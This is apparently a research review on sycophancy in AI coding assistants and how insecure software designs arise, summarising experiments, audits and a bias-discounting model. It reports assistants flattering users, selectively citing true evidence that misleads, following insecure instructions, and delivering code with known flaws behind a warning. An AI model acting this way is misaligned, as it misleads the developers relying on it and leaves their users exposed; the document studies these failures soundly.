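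The content of the conversations seems to have mattered more than their tone. Choices converged less when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the effect among the three measures of sycophancy. Choices converged more when conversations contained more checkable facts, but not when they were longer. These are correlations within the experiment, so they suggest an explanation but don't prove it. Praise also mattered less than content in the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used.

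Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, but their data allow a rough estimate of its effect. Across tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point of supportive arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that relationship continued below the baseline's 62%, a chatbot that argued both sides equally would narrow the gap by about another 0.13 standard deviations. Sycophancy in ordinary assistants may therefore limit how much they help, even though people do better with the assistant than without it.

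### How a user can discount a known bias

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect an assistant to lean their way and correct for it. In their model, the assistant has an honest but imperfect estimate *s* of the best answer, and the user leans in a direction *d*, which is +1 or −1. The assistant is rewarded for staying close to its estimate and also for moving towards the user. The message that best balances the two is

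*m* = *s* + β*d*

where β is the strength of its sycophancy. The user does not know β exactly but expects it to be about *b*. The user therefore subtracts *bd* from the message and averages what remains with their own initial estimate μ:

final view = (1 − *w*) × μ + *w* × (*m* − *bd*)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on three sources of uncertainty:

*w* = *U* / (*U* + *A* + *V*)

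*U* is the variance of the user's own estimate, *A* is the variance of the assistant's error, and *V* is the variance of the assistant's bias. Users give the advice more weight when they are unsure, and less when they find the assistant inaccurate or its bias unpredictable.

Suppose positive numbers favour a design and negative numbers count against it. The assistant's honest assessment is −2, and its bias is 3. A developer who likes the design receives −2 + 3 = +1, which the assistant might phrase as "this looks reasonable, though you could tighten access control later". A developer who expects the bias subtracts 3 and recovers the −2, a clear objection, while a naive developer takes the +1 as mild approval.

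The same assistant gives a colleague who dislikes the design a message of −2 − 3 = −5. The table shows where the two end up if the developer starts at +4, the colleague starts at −4, and each averages the advice with their starting view.

| | Initial view | Message received | Final view, expecting a bias of 3 | Final view, expecting no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in favour | +4 | +1 | +1 | +2.5 |
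| Colleague against | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Gap between them | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

In general, the gap changes by *w* × [2(β − *b*) − initial gap]. If people judge the bias correctly, the first term disappears and the advice brings them closer together, however sycophantic the assistant is. If the bias is stronger than they expect, they converge less, which fits the result for the more sycophantic chatbot.

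The naive pair in the table also move slightly closer. By the formula, people move apart only if the unexpected part of the bias is more than half the initial gap, or 4 in this case. With a bias of 5 and no discounting, the gap would grow from 8 to 9. The convergence in the experiment is therefore compatible with discounting but does not establish it, because people who took every message at face value could also have converged.

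The better evidence for discounting comes from people who use AI often and have had more chances to learn how it behaves. Among participants who used AI tools at least weekly, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest. This difference may also arise because frequent users ask better questions. Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how much bias participants expected, and they found no clear sign that the effect of the more sycophantic chatbot changed over the ten tasks. Most students in the debugging experiment never noticed the sycophancy, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called models that endorsed them objective. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people deliberately correct for sycophancy.

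### When there is nothing to decode

Discounting works in the model because the bias adds a fixed amount to the honest assessment. An honest −2 becomes +1, and an honest +2 becomes +5, so a user who subtracts 3 can recover the original scores and tell the two designs apart. If an assistant answers "great plan" in both cases, the user can't recover the difference by discounting. A user who knows this should ignore the answer and keep their initial view.

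Many assistants fall between these extremes. Suppose the one with a bias of 3 gives the developer only a verdict, and approves whenever its message would be positive, which means every design it honestly rates above −3. The developer can infer from an approval that the design is not among the very worst, but cannot tell a −2 from a +4. Asking for reasons and specific risks helps, because a detailed answer can convey more of the assessment than a verdict.

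An unpredictable bias is also hard to correct. If the user's own estimate and the assistant's error each have a variance of 4, the best weight for the advice is one half. If the bias also varies, with a variance of 8, the best weight is one quarter. Users could face this problem whenever a company updates its assistant, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or when the bias depends on how they phrase a question. The model also assumes that the bias is unrelated to whether the idea is good. If an assistant agrees most readily with the mistakes that developers find persuasive, its approval of those mistakes will still be too high after subtracting its average bias.

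Long conversations create another difficulty, because what the user says affects which evidence comes next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the simulation mentioned earlier, using 100-round conversations about a question with two possible answers. In each round, an ideally rational user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. With some probability, it picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion. Otherwise it reports one of the two truthfully at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

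Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial did so in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Other simulated users knew it might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. On average, these informed users behaved much as Conlon and Schwardmann's model predicts. They learned to distrust a very sycophantic chatbot and stayed close to their initial 50% belief, but they learned the truth from one that was only sometimes sycophantic.

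A minority of conversations went badly wrong, which the averages don't show. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, even informed users were confidently wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. These errors became rarer above 50%, because constant agreement is easy to detect. An assistant that is often honest can therefore be more dangerous to a wary user than one that always flatters.

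Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped users who assumed it was impartial, but a chatbot that selected truths misled informed users more often than one that could also invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect. An assistant could mislead the invoicing developer in the same way by listing real advantages, such as less code and fewer database queries, and leaving out the drawbacks.

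### Whether users want more agreement than they get

People can discount an assistant's bias most easily when it stays at the level they are used to, so it matters whether companies are making their assistants more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to economic questions, so it cannot show how the models behave after an hour of design work.

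Users did not seem to want more sycophancy either. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again, a choice that took effect for a randomly selected 1% of them. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they make it unlikely that users strongly want more agreement.

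Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer an endorsing AI, but the alternative was a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared two levels of endorsement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, covered a wider range. They gave each of 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week. One version had no special instructions, two had instructions to be more sycophantic, and an "objective" one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful.

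Neither of the more sycophantic versions earned significantly better ratings than the default. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But in a separate test, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic version. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

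People may like validation only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as an AI's replies became more validating.

Together, these findings give companies little commercial reason to make assistants either more or less agreeable. This suits users who already discount an assistant's agreement correctly, but it is less helpful to developers who would benefit from more pushback and might rate the assistant lower for providing it.

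### From small choices to system designs

Convergence is good only if it moves people towards a better answer. Suppose one developer wants to trust the browser's company ID and another wants to use the server's session record. If a chatbot brings their views closer together, the second developer has moved towards the flawed design. The gain in accuracy is therefore the more relevant result for engineering, but it rests on only seven tasks. One tested memory, and the descriptions of the other six contained everything needed to find the answer. A chatbot can calculate the odds for a bag of marbles from the problem statement, but it cannot know that some of the invoicing developer's customers are accountants who act for several companies unless the developer mentions it.

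Many of the tasks also allowed compromise. A participant who becomes less sure about doing 20 counting jobs can do ten, but there is no middle option when deciding whether the server checks who owns an invoice. In the worked example, the developer discounts the bias perfectly but still ends up at +1. The advice has halved the error, but a developer who builds any design with a positive score will still build the flawed one.

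Design conversations can also last far longer than the few minutes Conlon and Schwardmann allowed, in which the chatbot wrote about 160 words. Once the invoicing developer has settled on the browser's ID, the next questions may be about how the mobile app should send it and how to store it efficiently. In asking them, the developer takes the earlier decision for granted, and the assistant's answers supply more reasons to keep it. This resembles the feedback that Chandra and colleagues simulated. But a longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to mention a relevant risk. No experiment discussed here has measured which effect is stronger in design work.

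Specialists might do better than the general public. Software developers tend to use AI often, and frequent users converged more. Specialists also have firmer views, so advice moves them less. In the earlier example, a user whose own estimate had a variance of 4 gave the advice half the weight, while an expert with a variance of 1 would give it a fifth. A sycophantic assistant could then do the expert less harm, but an honest warning would also have less effect. An overconfident expert would give the warning too little weight.

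Even for general participants, the results may depend on the setting. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed choices with money at stake, and that confidence did not differ significantly between people with and without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity is involved, which could include an architect defending a design they have promoted for years.

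A project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy could test the discounting explanation more directly. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are studying AI advice on economically important decisions. They separately vary how far the AI shifts its answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters the user, and they ask people how much sycophancy they recognise. The experiment is still under way, and the team has not reported results.

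The average result is the hardest to apply to security. Suppose an assistant improves 99 of a team's 100 design decisions and saves a day of work on each. On the remaining one, it reassures a developer who would otherwise have found a flaw, and the repair takes 200 days. Overall, the team loses 101 days. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, many of which paid a bonus of up to $3, were not designed to detect such a loss.

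## The case that insecure designs come from questions nobody asked

The first two positions begin with a developer who proposes an idea to an assistant. According to the third, most insecure choices are never proposed. Suppose the invoicing developer asks a coding agent for a page where customers can see their invoices. The developer doesn't specify who may see which invoices, but the code needs some way to select them. The company ID is already in the page, so the agent has the browser send it to the server, and the page works on the first try. The developer never proposed trusting the browser, so the agent had no bad idea to approve, and neither of them thought of a permission check.

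Such gaps are easy to leave because people usually describe what software should do, while security is largely about what it should not allow. Customers will complain if they can't open an invoice, but they probably won't notice if they can open another company's.

If most flaws arise this way, a blunt assistant would build the same page as a flattering one, and an obliging assistant would add the permission check if asked. Better requirements and safer defaults would then improve security more than extra pushback would.

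### One sentence about passwords

The strongest experimental evidence for this position concerns passwords. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, had 21 computer science students and 80 freelance developers write the code that registers new users on a university social network. Safe systems store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. Before hashing, a good system adds a random value called a salt to each password, so that attackers can't use one precomputed table against everyone. It also uses a deliberately slow hash function, such as bcrypt, so that each guess takes longer.

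Participants could use any online source. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group received no extra instruction, and another received the sentence "Please use an AI Tool of your choice." A third received "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely," and the fourth received both sentences.

Solutions could earn up to 7 points, one each for hashing, salting, a long enough hash, enough repetitions of the hash function, a random salt, a long enough salt, and a function that needs a lot of memory. A simple hash with no salt typically earned 2 points. The usual bcrypt solution earned 6, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. The table gives the results for the freelancers, who had on average nine years of experience in software development.

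| Instruction (20 freelancers each) | Mean score of first version | First version had readable passwords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 |

Both groups that received the security sentence scored significantly higher than both groups that did not. The instruction to use AI made no significant difference, with or without the security sentence. Some freelancers ignored that instruction, but the security sentence made the most difference among those who reported following it. In that group, 12 of the 15 who didn't receive the security sentence submitted readable passwords, compared with none of the 13 who did.

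The result supports the third position because the sentence doesn't mention hashes, salts or bcrypt. People who scored 6 must have got the method from their own knowledge, the web or an assistant. The other groups had the same sources but no reason to consult them about security. When Yardim and colleagues asked the 41 freelancers who had stored passwords in readable form to store them securely, 35 submitted a new version. The average score in the group with no instructions rose from 1.3 to 5.2.

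Sycophancy does not easily explain this pattern. The assistants were presumably just as agreeable in every group, and participants did not need to ask whether readable passwords were acceptable. An agreeable assistant will provide secure storage when asked for it.

People also seem to overestimate how often they would think of security unprompted. Of the 40 freelancers who received the security sentence, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it, but only six of the 40 who did not receive it hashed the passwords in their first version. Developers left out security before AI assistants existed, too. In an earlier study by Naiakshina and colleagues, which the freelancer study partly repeats, every student without a security instruction stored the passwords as plain text.

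However, the students' screen recordings show that some assistants raised security without being asked. One student asked ChatGPT about validating passwords, and the reply mentioned bcrypt among several suggestions for making the code work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt and later told the interviewer they had not been aware of security. Another student, who had received the security sentence, ignored unrequested advice to hash and salt the passwords while still trying to get the program to run. A risk may therefore go unaddressed even when an assistant mentions it in passing.

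The wording of later questions mattered too. ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt with a salt to one student, who had trouble adding the library. The student then asked, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". The new answer used a hash but no salt, and the student's solution scored 2.

False beliefs, as well as unasked questions, led to insecure designs. Six freelancers kept their original version even after the reminder, mostly because they believed the passwords were already protected. Several had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and some of them called it encryption. The reminder did not help these people, who needed someone to correct that belief.

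The students took part in 2023 and the freelancers in 2024, so current assistants may well hash passwords by default. Password storage also suits a one-sentence instruction unusually well, because the problem is well known, the solution is standard, and the sentence names exactly what to protect. An instruction to "keep the invoices secure" might lead an agent to encrypt them and still send them to any customer who supplies another company's ID. To write a more useful instruction, the developer would already have to know that customers can change what their browsers send.

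### What finished applications leave out

Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and having an AI agent write nearly all of the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports an audit of 200 live web applications from open-source projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. AI tools flagged possible vulnerabilities, and two researchers confirmed 1,186 of them. At least one was found in 91% of the applications. The most common type was broken access control, which includes the invoicing flaw and affected 64% of the applications.

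Two of the researchers then examined the code, its history and any comments to work out how each vulnerability had arisen.

| How the vulnerability arose | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The request left out a necessary security rule | A page displays outside text without making it harmless | 55.5% |
| The agent took a shortcut suited to a demo | The browser stores login tokens in an easily reversible form | 14.7% |
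| A protection did not reach the whole project | A new access check skips 11 older functions | 9.3% |
| A fix for an error weakened security | A login with a fixed password bypasses the normal one | 8.4% |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | The user publishes database backups along with the code | 6.1% |
| Nobody finished temporary code | The login never checks the password | 4.2% |
| The code relied on an invented technical fact | The program calls an encryption function that does not exist | 1.1% |
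| The instructions were insecure | A simple letter-shifting cipher "protects" a secret key | 0.8% |

The last row is the closest match to an assistant endorsing a bad idea. In that example, the agent followed an instruction in the project's development guide to disguise a secret OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher so that the team could safely publish it with the code. A Caesar cipher replaces each character with one a fixed distance away. An assistant with better judgement would have objected that anyone who can read the code can also undo the cipher.

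On these figures, missing rules caused about 70 times as many vulnerabilities as insecure instructions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they undercounted insecure instructions, because they could identify one only if it survived in the project's files or comments. But the true number would have to be about 37 times their count to match missing rules, assuming all the extra cases came from the first row.

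The audit in the first row shows that vibe-coded applications often lack basic protections, but it is less reliable evidence of whether anyone had discussed them. The researchers could see that a rule was missing from the code but generally did not have the conversations behind it. If the invoicing developer had written in a chat that the server could trust the browser, and the agent had agreed, the finished project might contain no trace of the exchange. The researchers would then attribute the flaw to an unstated rule.

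The demo shortcuts and careless fixes, which together account for 23% of the vulnerabilities, don't clearly support either side of the argument. In many of these cases, the agent probably made the insecure choice and the user accepted it, perhaps without reading the code. An assistant that agreed less with the user would not have helped, because the user was the one agreeing.

A similar gap between the qualities users ask for and those they don't appears outside security. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) made ten applications with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They worked far more systematically than most vibe coders. Cursor listed the requirements for each application, a researcher reviewed the list, and together they built and tested one feature at a time. The applications averaged almost 17,000 lines of code and met 91% of their requirements.

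One code-analysis tool nevertheless reported 1,305 design issues, and a second reported 3,193, not counting false alarms that the researchers removed. The first tool found duplicated code most often. One vocabulary application created easy, medium and hard quizzes with three nearly identical blocks of code, so a developer who fixed a mistake in one would have to remember to fix the other two. The second tool also found 194 accessibility problems, such as form labels that were not linked to their fields, which makes forms difficult to use with a screen reader. Kashif and colleagues recommend stating accessibility requirements explicitly.

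These results are only indirect evidence about security architecture. Most of the issues concerned how easy a single function or file would be to maintain, and the researchers note that their tools may miss system-wide problems, such as unclear boundaries between modules. The results fit the idea that agents neglect what nobody requests, but they do not show how much a request would have helped, because the researchers did not make a second version of each application with explicit quality requirements.

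### How a detailed request can make things worse

Deng and colleagues directly tested the effect of different requests. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature and checked whether the flaw came back. The standard setup used GPT-5.6-Terra and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other setups each changed one thing, and the agent attempted every task three times in each setup, for a total of 1,680 runs. None of the requests mentioned the relevant security rule.

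| Change to the standard setup | Runs that reproduced the flaw | Runs that reproduced it, unstated rules only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Give the agent a guide to secure coding | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Use a stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% |
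| Use a weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Write a detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Adding the words "ready for production" to the request reduced flaws from unstated rules by three quarters, even though the words do not mention security. The model evidently could already follow many of these rules, but the short request did not lead it to do so. Asking the agent to review its own changes made no difference to these flaws, perhaps because a review for mistakes may not include a search for missing requirements. A stronger model did not help either, so developers cannot assume that the next model will fill in the requirements they leave out.

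The last row complicates the third position. The detailed requests contained the kind of technical instructions an experienced developer might give, and they raised the rate by 20 percentage points. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records of their work that the agents followed these specifications more literally, leaving less room for their own judgement about security. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

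If it is correct, architects may face more risk than beginners in one respect. A beginner who asks for an invoice page leaves the agent free to choose a safe way to identify the customer. An architect who writes "the page sends the company ID and the server returns the matching invoices" has already made that choice, and the agent may carry it out. As the third position predicts, the architect has not asked about access control, but the architect has also given the agent a flawed plan to accept.

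Four of the 70 flaws had come from insecure instructions, so each setup had only 12 runs for these flaws. The agent reproduced the flaw in one of the 12 runs with the standard request, three with "ready for production" and seven with the detailed request. The differences are only suggestive with so few cases, but asking for production quality may get the agent to apply a rule the developer forgot without getting it to override an insecure instruction.

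### Supplying the missing questions

If the main problem is that nobody asks about security, a standard list of requirements could take the place of those questions. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web applications twice, once from a basic prompt and once from the same prompt with ten security requirements added at the end. The requirements were the same for all six applications and did not hint at any application's likely weaknesses.

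The applications had 51 confirmed weaknesses without the list and 24 with it. All 13 weaknesses rated critical or high were in the versions without the list. One of the ten items was an instruction to check each user's permission for each resource and to refuse access by default. That would cover the invoicing flaw, and a developer could paste it into a request without having thought about company IDs.

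Andročec made each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. He also cites a contrary result from SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 realistic programming tasks, in which short hints about vulnerabilities did little to make an agent's code more secure. He cautiously suggests that a fairly complete list may work where a brief hint does not. If so, the password result may not extend to whole applications. One sentence can be enough when a task has one obvious secret to protect, but a whole application has many places where security can fail.

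Another approach is to teach developers which questions to ask. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), 12 developers used GPT-5.2 to build parts of a system for managing user accounts. The written requirements described only what the system should do. The developers then took a course that taught them to state in their prompts who may do what, which inputs to accept, how to handle errors and what they were assuming about security. After the course, they built a second, comparable set of features.

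The number of confirmed weaknesses fell from 162 to 111, and the number of critical ones from 24 to 5. The researchers' main measure was total severity, with each weakness scored from one to four, and it fell by 38% (p = .0059). Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one did worse.

| Type of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
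| Who may access which data | 30 | 14 |
| Secrets and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Sessions and trust in the browser | 8 | 8 |

Kharma and colleagues note that the gains were largest for rules a developer can easily put into a prompt, such as "Customers may see only their own company's invoices." The training achieved little for secure encryption and protection against abuse, which depend more on framework settings and specialist knowledge.

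Everyone took the training between the two rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and without a comparison group that repeated the work untrained, it is impossible to tell how much. The training also combined security lessons with a prompt template, so it is unclear which of them helped. After the training, the developers' submissions still had more than nine weaknesses each on average. Better questions evidently remove some serious flaws, but these developers still left some important questions unasked or did not get good answers to them.

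### Complacent or sycophantic

An assistant that builds whatever the request describes, flaws included, does not seem to be flattering anyone. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) propose calling such behaviour "complacency", a structural tendency to go along with the user because the model's training data, reward signals and design favour agreement over correction. They argue that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, but a language model has no interests and seeks no advantage.

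Germani and Spitale argue that people who think of a model as a flatterer may try to correct its character and overlook the responsibility of the companies that rewarded agreement. They also argue that complacency is easier to measure than flattery because it requires no assumptions about motives. Researchers can measure how often a model accepts a false premise, how often it corrects a mistake without being asked, and how much its answer changes when the user rephrases a question.

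The objection about motives is fair, but it does little to weaken research that defines sycophancy by what the model does. Most of the measures Germani and Spitale propose would also work in a study of sycophancy. Replacing the word "sycophancy" would not affect how often an assistant tells the invoicing developer that the company ID from the browser is safe.

The word "complacency" does suit the third position in one way, because it ordinarily covers a failure to respond to danger, whether or not anyone has expressed an opinion about it. A night guard who never checks the back door is complacent but not sycophantic. Germani and Spitale do not develop this sense of the word. They are mainly concerned with models that reinforce what users already believe, and their remedies depend on the user holding a view. For example, they recommend asking "Is X true or false?" instead of "Explain why X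 is true", which does not help a developer who has never thought about X.

In 90 of the 434 runs in the replay experiment that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. Germani and Spitale write that models show almost no tendency to examine users' claims unless prompted, but that describes these runs poorly. The agent had already identified the problem, so examining the request more closely would not have prevented the flaw.

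The most useful part of the argument may be its point about responsibility. Germani and Spitale warn that teaching people to write better prompts can shift responsibility away from the institutions that promote these tools. The phrase "questions nobody asked" may carry the same risk, because it sounds like a criticism of the people who failed to ask. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem in vibe coding, where the agent does most of the design work but the user, who may know nothing about security, is still responsible for checking it.

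### Whether silence is a form of validation

Validation by omission happens when an assistant doesn't mention a risk and the user takes its silence as approval. The more of an assistant's silences about risks fit this definition, the more the third position is an argument about sycophancy.

One answer is that overlooking an unstated requirement is a separate failure from agreeing with a developer's bad idea. When a developer asks only for an invoice page, the request contains no opinion for the assistant to defer to or dispute, so training it to disagree more often would not help. An insecure page would result from the missing requirement and the assistant's habit of supplying whatever works. To prevent this, the assistant would need to choose a safer default or ask who may see which invoices.

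The other answer is based on the effect on the user. A developer who receives a working page has some reason to think the plan behind it was sound, particularly if the assistant has corrected other mistakes. Someone who expects corrections, like the student in the debugging experiment, takes silence as approval, whatever the reason for it. Ye and colleagues also count it as sycophancy when an assistant writes code without correcting the premise behind it.

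Each answer is right in some cases, depending mostly on what the developer has said. In each row of the table, the agent writes the same insecure code without comment.

| What the developer says | Likely reason for the silence | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Show customers their invoices." | Nobody stated the requirement | A safer default, or a question about who may see what |
| "Have the page send the company ID." | The requirement is missing, or the agent is deferring to the instruction | A safer default that the agent applies even to explicit instructions, or pushback |
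| "The front end filters by company, so the server can trust the ID." | The agent has left a false premise uncorrected | Pushback |

Only the last case clearly involves sycophancy as well as silence. The middle case is probably common among experienced developers, and it resembles the detailed requests that made agents less secure in the replay experiment. The developer gives an instruction without a reason, so an observer can't tell whether the agent missed the risk or deferred to the developer's choice.

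An experiment could separate failures caused by deference from other failures by changing only what the developer appears to believe. In a hypothetical example, an assistant fails to mention a security risk in 40 of 100 conversations when the request is neutral, and in 65 of 100 when the developer adds that the front end already filters the data. The additional 25 failures are probably due to deference, but removing it would still leave the 40 that occur when the developer expresses no opinion. A researcher who tested only the confident version would count 65 failures and could attribute all of them to sycophancy.

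## Whether assistants accept flawed technical proposals

In recent tests, when the user, the request or the existing code was wrong, models usually built on the mistake without comment, but many could identify it when asked to look. Much of the problem may therefore be that they don't check for mistakes or don't object to them, though some of the tests can't distinguish this from an inability to recognize them.

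### False premises in coding problems

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, tested whether models notice that a programming exercise is faulty. To build their benchmark, FPBench, they took 600 short exercises from two standard collections and made three faulty versions of each, for a total of 1,800 problems.

One version contains a comment or hint that contradicts what the code should do. Another lacks a random detail, such as a constant or an operator. The third lacks an important piece of information. To choose that piece, the researchers scored every piece by how much removing it lowers the chance of correct code, how much it narrows down the possible programs, and how it interacts with the other pieces. They then deleted the piece with the second-highest score.

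Fifteen models attempted the faulty problems with and without an instruction to check the premises before answering. The table gives the average share of problems in which a model reported the error.

| What is wrong with the problem | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading comment or hint | 28% | 61% |
| A random detail is missing | 26% | 64% |
| An important piece of information is missing | 30% | 68% |

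The models varied widely in the share of errors they reported. Without an instruction to check for errors, DeepSeek-R1 reported 57% of them and o4-mini reported 12%. GPT-4.1 reported 23% without the instruction and 81% with it.

Only the misleading comments and hints resemble the invoicing developer's belief that the front end protects the data. The deletions are more like an unstated requirement, and a model that fills a small gap with the obvious guess may be doing what the user wants. The exercises are also far simpler than a system design, and newer models have replaced all 15.

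A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues did not report how often the instruction led models to claim errors in sound problems. A model that claimed an error in every problem would get a perfect score.

### Less willing to object or less able to tell

An assistant may accept a flawed design because it can't tell flawed designs from sound ones, or because it can tell them apart fairly well but objects only when it has very strong grounds.

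Suppose an assistant reviews 100 flawed designs and 100 sound ones. It objects to 80 of the flawed designs (hits) and 20 of the sound ones (false alarms). After an update, it objects to 60 flawed designs and 8 sound ones. It now misses twice as many flaws, so it would seem worse at security on a test that used only flawed designs. But it also raises fewer than half as many false alarms.

Psychologists separate the two explanations with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

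*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The analysis assumes that every design arouses some level of suspicion, that flawed designs arouse more on average, and that the assistant objects when its suspicion exceeds a threshold. *d′* is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed designs and the average for sound ones. Raising the threshold reduces both hits and false alarms but does not change *d′*.

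| Hypothetical assistant | Hits | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| Less willing to object | 60% | 8% | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 |
| Less able to tell | 60% | 40% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.51 |

The update in the example made the assistant less willing to object but hardly changed its ability to tell flawed designs from sound ones. A developer could recover the lost objections by asking for criticism more insistently, but the old false alarms would return too. With the assistant in the last row, a more insistent request would mostly produce objections unrelated to whether the design is flawed.

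GPT-4.1's improvement on FPBench could reflect a better ability to distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, or only a greater readiness to report errors. Suppose it wrongly reported errors in 2% of sound problems without the instruction and in 33% with it. Its *d′* would be about 1.3 in both cases, so only its readiness to report errors would have increased. If false alarms had stayed at 2%, *d′* would have risen to about 2.9, a large improvement in discrimination.

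### How context changes a security verdict

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models caught real vulnerabilities and how often they flagged safe code. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether 870 C and C++ functions were safe. Half of the functions contained a known vulnerability, and the other half were the corrected versions. The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the sentence or two in the request that described the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier check.

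Each row of the table compares a reassuring version of the request with an alarming one. The last two columns give the average difference in percentage points across the eight models.

| Reassuring version | Alarming version | Extra vulnerable functions flagged | Extra corrected functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | +11 | +11 |
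| A long-time contributor known for efficient code wrote it | A first-time contributor with a record of inefficient code wrote it | +15 | +14 |
| Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach | +25 | +26 |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify violations of security guidelines | +20 | +18 |
| An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | +15 | +14 |
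| The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass | +12 | +13 |

The alarming versions led the models to flag more vulnerable functions, but also about as many extra corrected ones. Across all models and versions, each additional percentage point of hits came with 0.994 points of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the wording changes how willing a model is to call code vulnerable without making it better at identifying vulnerable code.

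However, the models had little ability to lose in this test, because they could barely tell vulnerable functions from corrected ones. Only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, the same as if they had flagged functions at random. The task is unusually hard because a vulnerable function and its corrected version often differ by a few lines. When a model can't tell the two apart, its hits and false alarms have to rise and fall together. An assistant with some ability to tell them apart, like the one in the hypothetical update, would lose more hits than false alarms as it became less willing to flag functions. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes this willingness, but it provides little evidence of how well assistants recognize flaws in easier problems, such as an obviously insecure design.

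The models also gave poor reasons for some of their correct verdicts. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a security expert had written them. It named the real vulnerability in two cases, was partly right in two more and was wrong in five.

Not every model responded as expected. GPT-5.2 found fewer vulnerabilities when the request said that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed almost unaffected by the author's identity on average, but only because opposite reactions nearly cancelled out. It missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was the expert, and another 15 only when the author was the junior developer. The purpose of the review had the most consistent effect, with every model flagging more code when the request emphasised threats or violations.

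Compared with a neutral request, asking for violations raised hits by 16 points on average, while the sentence about preventing delays lowered them by 25. None of the requests contained a user opinion for the assistant to agree with. A developer who asks an assistant to "verify that this design follows our security guidelines" may thus receive a milder review without having said that the design is good.

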